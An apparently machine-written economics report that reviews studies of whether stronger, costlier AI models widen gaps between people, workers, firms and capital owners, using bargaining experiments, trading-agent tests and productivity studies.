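In ordinary production, customers pay people for what they produce, and a months-old model is as useful as it was when new. But success in a contest, such as bargaining, trading or racing to market, depends on being ahead of the other side.

Suppose two bookkeepers each finish 10 sets of accounts a day with last year's model, at $50 a set. A new model would let them finish 11. They are also bidding against each other for a $100,000 contract, and the new model would make a bid 10% better. Economists often describe such contests with this formula:

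chance of winning = *a*ʳ / (*a*ʳ + *b*ʳ)

Here *a* is the quality of the bookkeeper's own bid, *b* is the quality of the rival's, and *r* measures how strongly the client favours the better bid. If *r* is 1, a 10% better bid wins only 52% of the time. If *r* is 10, it wins 72% of the time, which gives these results:

| Who has the new model | Daily earnings, first and second bookkeeper | Expected winnings, first and second bookkeeper |
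|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500 and $500 | $50,000 and $50,000 |
| Only the first | $550 and $500 | $72,200 and $27,800 |
| Both | $550 and $550 | $50,000 and $50,000 |

When only the first bookkeeper upgrades, the second earns as much as before from ordinary accounts but loses almost half of the expected contest winnings. If both upgrade, neither gains anything in the contest, and both pay for the model. Each still has a reason to buy it, because it is worth up to $22,200 to a bookkeeper who is the only one to have it.

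People who fall behind can lose income in production work too. If every other bookkeeper gets 10% faster and competition lowers the price to $45.45 a set, the one with the old model earns about $455 a day instead of $500. That loss is no larger than the difference in productivity, whereas in a contest, a 10% difference in quality can lead to a much larger difference in income.

### Agents that bargain with each other

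In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's knew the buyer's budget. Each model played both roles against every other model, over 50 products and five budgets, with up to 30 rounds of offers.

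To measure the cost of having a weaker agent, one study used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. It compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. Against a strong seller, buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with a strong one. Against a strong buyer, sellers with a weak agent received 7% to 14% less than sellers with a strong one.

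The paper describes the second figure as lower earnings for the seller, but that figure measures the sale price, and profit can fall by much more. DeepSeek-R1 gave buyers an average discount of 6.11%, while GPT-3.5 gave 17.35%. In a hypothetical sale of a $100 product that cost the seller $75, the profit would be $18.89 with DeepSeek-R1 and $7.65 with GPT-3.5, about 60% less.

Weaker agents also broke their instructions more often. The smaller Qwen model exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. All of these models are now obsolete, and GPT-3.5 was already old when Zhu and colleagues tested it, so the gap between two current models could be smaller. The negotiations were also simulated, so the study could not measure whether people felt cheated.

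In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In December 2025, the employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each got an agent with a $100 budget, and the agents traded for a week without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees then exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

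For the same item, sellers using Opus got $2.68 more than sellers using Haiku, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers using Haiku. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller. People also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku.

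Participants mostly didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, which could easily be chance. Shoppers who can't tell that their agent got a poor price have little reason to switch agents, so competition may not correct this disadvantage.

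The participants were all volunteers from one company, Anthropic, which sells the stronger model, Opus. The agents chose their own trading partners, so part of the price difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities. But Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, which strengthens the experiment.

If both sides move from Haiku to Opus, the seller's gain of $2.68 and the buyer's saving of $2.45 nearly cancel, leaving the price only 23 cents higher. As in the bookkeepers' contest, the price benefit comes from having a stronger model than the other side, although the extra deals may benefit both sides.

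The value of a stronger agent also grows with the size of the deal. Each person in the all-Opus market took part in about five deals, so an advantage of $2.50 a deal comes to roughly $13, less than the $24 cost of one example job on Claude Fable 5.2. On a $20,000 car, even the 1% to 2% that Zhu and colleagues found for buyers would be $200 to $400. People who make large purchases therefore have more reason to pay for a strong agent, and they tend to be richer.

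A more recent study suggests that the most expensive model isn't always the best negotiator. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Among OpenAI's models, switching the buyer from GPT-5.2 to the weaker GPT-5 mini reduced its share of the gains from 37.9% to 35.2% against the same seller. But capability didn't decide the outcome between models from different companies. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models.

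A more serious problem was that the cheapest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-priced models and none for the best ones. A small firm could avoid most of these losses by using a mid-priced model or by adding ordinary code that rejects any unprofitable contract.

Instructions can matter more than the model. Liang and Xu told the agents how costly delay was, and these settings explained 90% of the variation in how the two sides split the gains. A firm can change its own agent's setting for free if it knows how. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Imas and colleagues also found that results were more unequal when people wrote instructions for agents than when they negotiated for themselves. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made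 no significant difference. Telling an agent to be tough may matter less than choosing when it should wait and when it should settle.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would be hard to introduce, because a merchant with a strong agent has no reason to turn away customers with weak ones.

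### Trading against everyone else

Financial markets are a harder contest, because a trader has to beat many rivals who may be using the same model. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models on three periods of the American stock market, withholding each news item until the minute it was published. No agent showed significant skill across 91 runs. In the median run, 78% of the return came from the overall market's rise or fall and from favouring certain types of stock.

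Luck could also easily be mistaken for skill. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Wang tested small and mid-priced models, so a flagship model might do better. But *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which had models trade in live markets for 50 days, found that high scores on general tests didn't necessarily lead to better returns.

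Some professionals seem to profit from AI. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% more a year than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk. Other kinds of fund gained nothing. Sheng and colleagues credit both the successful funds' AI specialists and ChatGPT's ability to analyse information about companies. The May 2025 version of the paper reported no significant gain for smaller and younger hedge funds.

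Larger funds probably gain more from AI, even if all funds pay the same price for tokens, because the same percentage improvement in returns is worth more to them. An extra 3% a year on a $1 billion fund is $30 million, which would pay for a large research team. On a $10 million fund it is $300,000, enough for perhaps one or two specialists.

An early lead in AI doesn't necessarily last or compound. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, which follows AI-driven investing since the early 2010s, found that hedge funds using AI did better than others at first, but that their advantage then shrank, even for the earliest adopters. Much of that period came before modern language models.

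### When AI helps weaker workers most

The best-known early studies found that AI narrowed gaps between workers. In an experiment Noy and Zhang published in 2023, ChatGPT saved people a lot of time on professional writing and helped the weaker writers most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant for 5,172 customer-support workers. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, with smaller gains and occasional declines in quality among the most experienced workers. Novices gained 34%, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

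Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found a different result in Kenya in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly chose which of 640 small-business owners got an AI adviser based on GPT-4, then tracked revenue and profit. They found no clear average effect. Owners whose businesses were already weak did almost 10% worse with the adviser, while the strongest may have done more than 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed.

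*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI learning materials at a university, offers a good explanation for the contrast. AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker workers lack, or when its output on the task is reliably good. The support assistant was trained on the best workers' conversations, so it passed their methods on to novices. AI widens gaps when users have to judge which suggestions are good, as the Kenyan owners did.

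Judging AI output well may be a separate skill from knowing the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without a language model. The gains depended on how well people could draw out, filter and check the model's answers, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. People who did this badly gained little or did worse. Giving people diagrams of the main concepts made the results less unequal, so training and good materials may be a cheap way to reduce this gap.

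If stronger models give advice that needs less judgement, the people with the weakest judgement have the most to gain from them, so the price of a frontier model would hurt weaker workers in particular. But the Kenyan experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether a better one would have helped the owners who lost money.

### An expensive model against a cheap one

Nearly all of the studies above compare AI with no AI. This report's question requires comparing a person who has an expensive model with a person who has a cheap one. If AI raises output by 50% but the expensive model adds only 5% to that, price alone can't create much of a gap between them.

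*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 300 professional translators worked with one of 13 models or with none. Each tenfold increase in training computation raised earnings per minute by 16%. It also saved slower translators 21% of their time and faster ones 5%, so stronger models narrowed the gap between them. But a model of the size that Noy and Zhang had tested delivered about 73% of the gain from the largest one.

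A second experiment, by Merali (2025), involved more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Access to any of 13 models raised their base earnings per minute by 81%. Each year of model progress cut the time for a task by 8%, which allows about 8.7% more work in an hour (1/0.92). A separate estimate in dollars is larger, at about $14 an hour for each year of progress. Both yearly estimates may be too high because Merali counted people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the trend probably includes part of the gap between having AI and having none.

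Even a small gain in speed can favour people who already earn more, because the gain is worth more to them and the tokens cost everyone the same. For someone who keeps the full value of the extra work, a stronger model pays for itself if

hourly earnings × gain in speed > extra cost of tokens per hour

Suppose a worker uses $2 of Claude Fable 5.2 an hour, and the same tokens would cost 50 cents on Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Fable makes the work 8.7% faster, the extra $1.50 pays off for anyone who earns more than about $17 an hour. A consultant in Zurich would gain from the stronger model, while a translator in Dakar who earns $5 an hour would lose money on it. These token costs are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any model that saves time.

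Merali also found that people missed much of the benefit of stronger models. On analysis and writing tasks, the best models scored above 6 out of 7 when working alone, while people using a model averaged about 4.35, however good the model was. They improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. Participants had only a text chat, and a typical task took 26 minutes, so the result may not apply to agents that work for hours.

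Two studies from 2026 cover agents in real software work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses the export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days in June. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored almost 11 points lower on a well-known coding test. Hua compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout, measuring the share of proposed code changes that developers accepted into their projects within a week.

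With Fable 5, that share was only 1.4 percentage points higher (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied developers who upgraded to newer Claude models at other times in 2026. They got 2.4% more changes accepted per week than developers who didn't upgrade (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). After Fable 5 came back, it was named in only 27% of its former users' changes, compared with 82% in the three days before the order. Many of them evidently didn't think they needed it for their usual work, or didn't want to pay for it.

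But the measure had little room to improve, because developers were already accepting more than 90% of the changes before Fable 5 came out. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of the changes were accepted by the person who had proposed them. The study also can't show whether the stronger model saved time or produced better code. Its interval for weekly output includes the 8.7% gain from Merali's experiment, so the two studies don't conflict. Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model can already do.

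*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that put no limit on their use of AI. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as the developer gained experience. The gains were similar for junior and senior staff, and they weren't clearly larger after any of three frontier-model releases. This is only weak evidence about the effect of stronger models, because the company's records didn't show which model each developer used. The study provides better evidence that practice matters, which supports Jasani's point that a firm able to pay for months of learning has an advantage.

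These studies mostly tested shorter tasks or work that an older model could already do. Stronger models have a much larger advantage on whole jobs, such as those in the Remote Labor Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Gaps between workers

A narrower gap in productivity doesn't always narrow the gap in pay. Suppose a novice resolves 2 customer complaints an hour and an experienced worker resolves 3. If AI raises the novice's output by 34%, to 2.68, and does nothing for the experienced worker, the experienced worker's lead falls from 50% to 12%. The employer could pay the novice more, or it could stop paying extra for experience, which would make wages more equal by lowering the higher ones.

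Novices benefit only if firms still hire them. Sharp and colleagues cite studies of industries exposed to AI in which junior hiring has fallen while senior employment has held steady or grown. Economy-wide studies show much less change, and most of this evidence predates the common use of agents. Still, AI could narrow the gap between a firm's employees while widening the gap between those employees and the people the firm no longer hires.

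Weaker workers also tend to depend on AI more. In an experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that the lowest-rated fifth of new customer-service workers had a usage rate of 39.3% for an AI assistant, compared with 18.3% for the highest-rated fifth. If an employer switches to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes, weaker workers are likely to suffer more.

### Gaps between firms

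When two firms' sales grow by the same percentage, the ratio between them stays the same but the gap in dollars widens. In online retail experiments, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found little evidence that small and large sellers gained at different rates. If AI raises sales by 5%, a shop with $20,000 in sales gains $1,000 and one with $2 million gains $100,000. The larger shop can spend more on AI the next year, but its sales are still 100 times the smaller shop's.

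The ratio can shift towards large firms when they compete with small ones for the same contract or profitable trade. The evidence for this comes mainly from hedge funds and small bargaining experiments. Nobody has yet shown that firms with frontier models take customers from otherwise similar firms with cheaper ones.

### Gaps between labour and capital

Who keeps the gain depends partly on who runs the model. Merali's participants were paid by the task, so they kept the whole benefit of working faster. An employee on a fixed salary who finishes early may just get more work. Sharp and colleagues warn that agents able to manage whole business processes could speed up a shift of national income from workers to owners of capital.

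Results on the Remote Labor Index show how a stronger model might contribute to this shift. Suppose a client who normally pays a freelancer $500 for a project tries an agent first and pays someone $20 to check the result. If the agent fails, the client hires the freelancer. The table assumes that a run costs $24 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $12 with Claude Opus 5.5, and that Fable succeeds 41.3% of the time and Opus 21.3%, as they did on that test.

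| Average per project | No AI | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $500.00 | $425.50 | $337.50 |
| Freelancer receives | $500.00 | $393.50 | $293.50 |
| AI company receives | $0 | $12.00 | $24.00 |
| Checker receives | $0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |

The more expensive model saves the client about $160 per project, more than twice as much as the cheaper one. It also reduces the freelancer's income by about $206, compared with $106 for the cheaper model. As cheaper models reach the same success rate, the client will save more, but the freelancer's income won't recover.

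The freelancer could run the agent instead. Each successful run would save hours of work, and the freelancer would still collect $500, as long as clients didn't use the agent directly and rivals didn't cut their prices. A freelancer with loyal customers might keep much of that gain for years, while one who competes online for jobs from strangers would probably lose it quickly.
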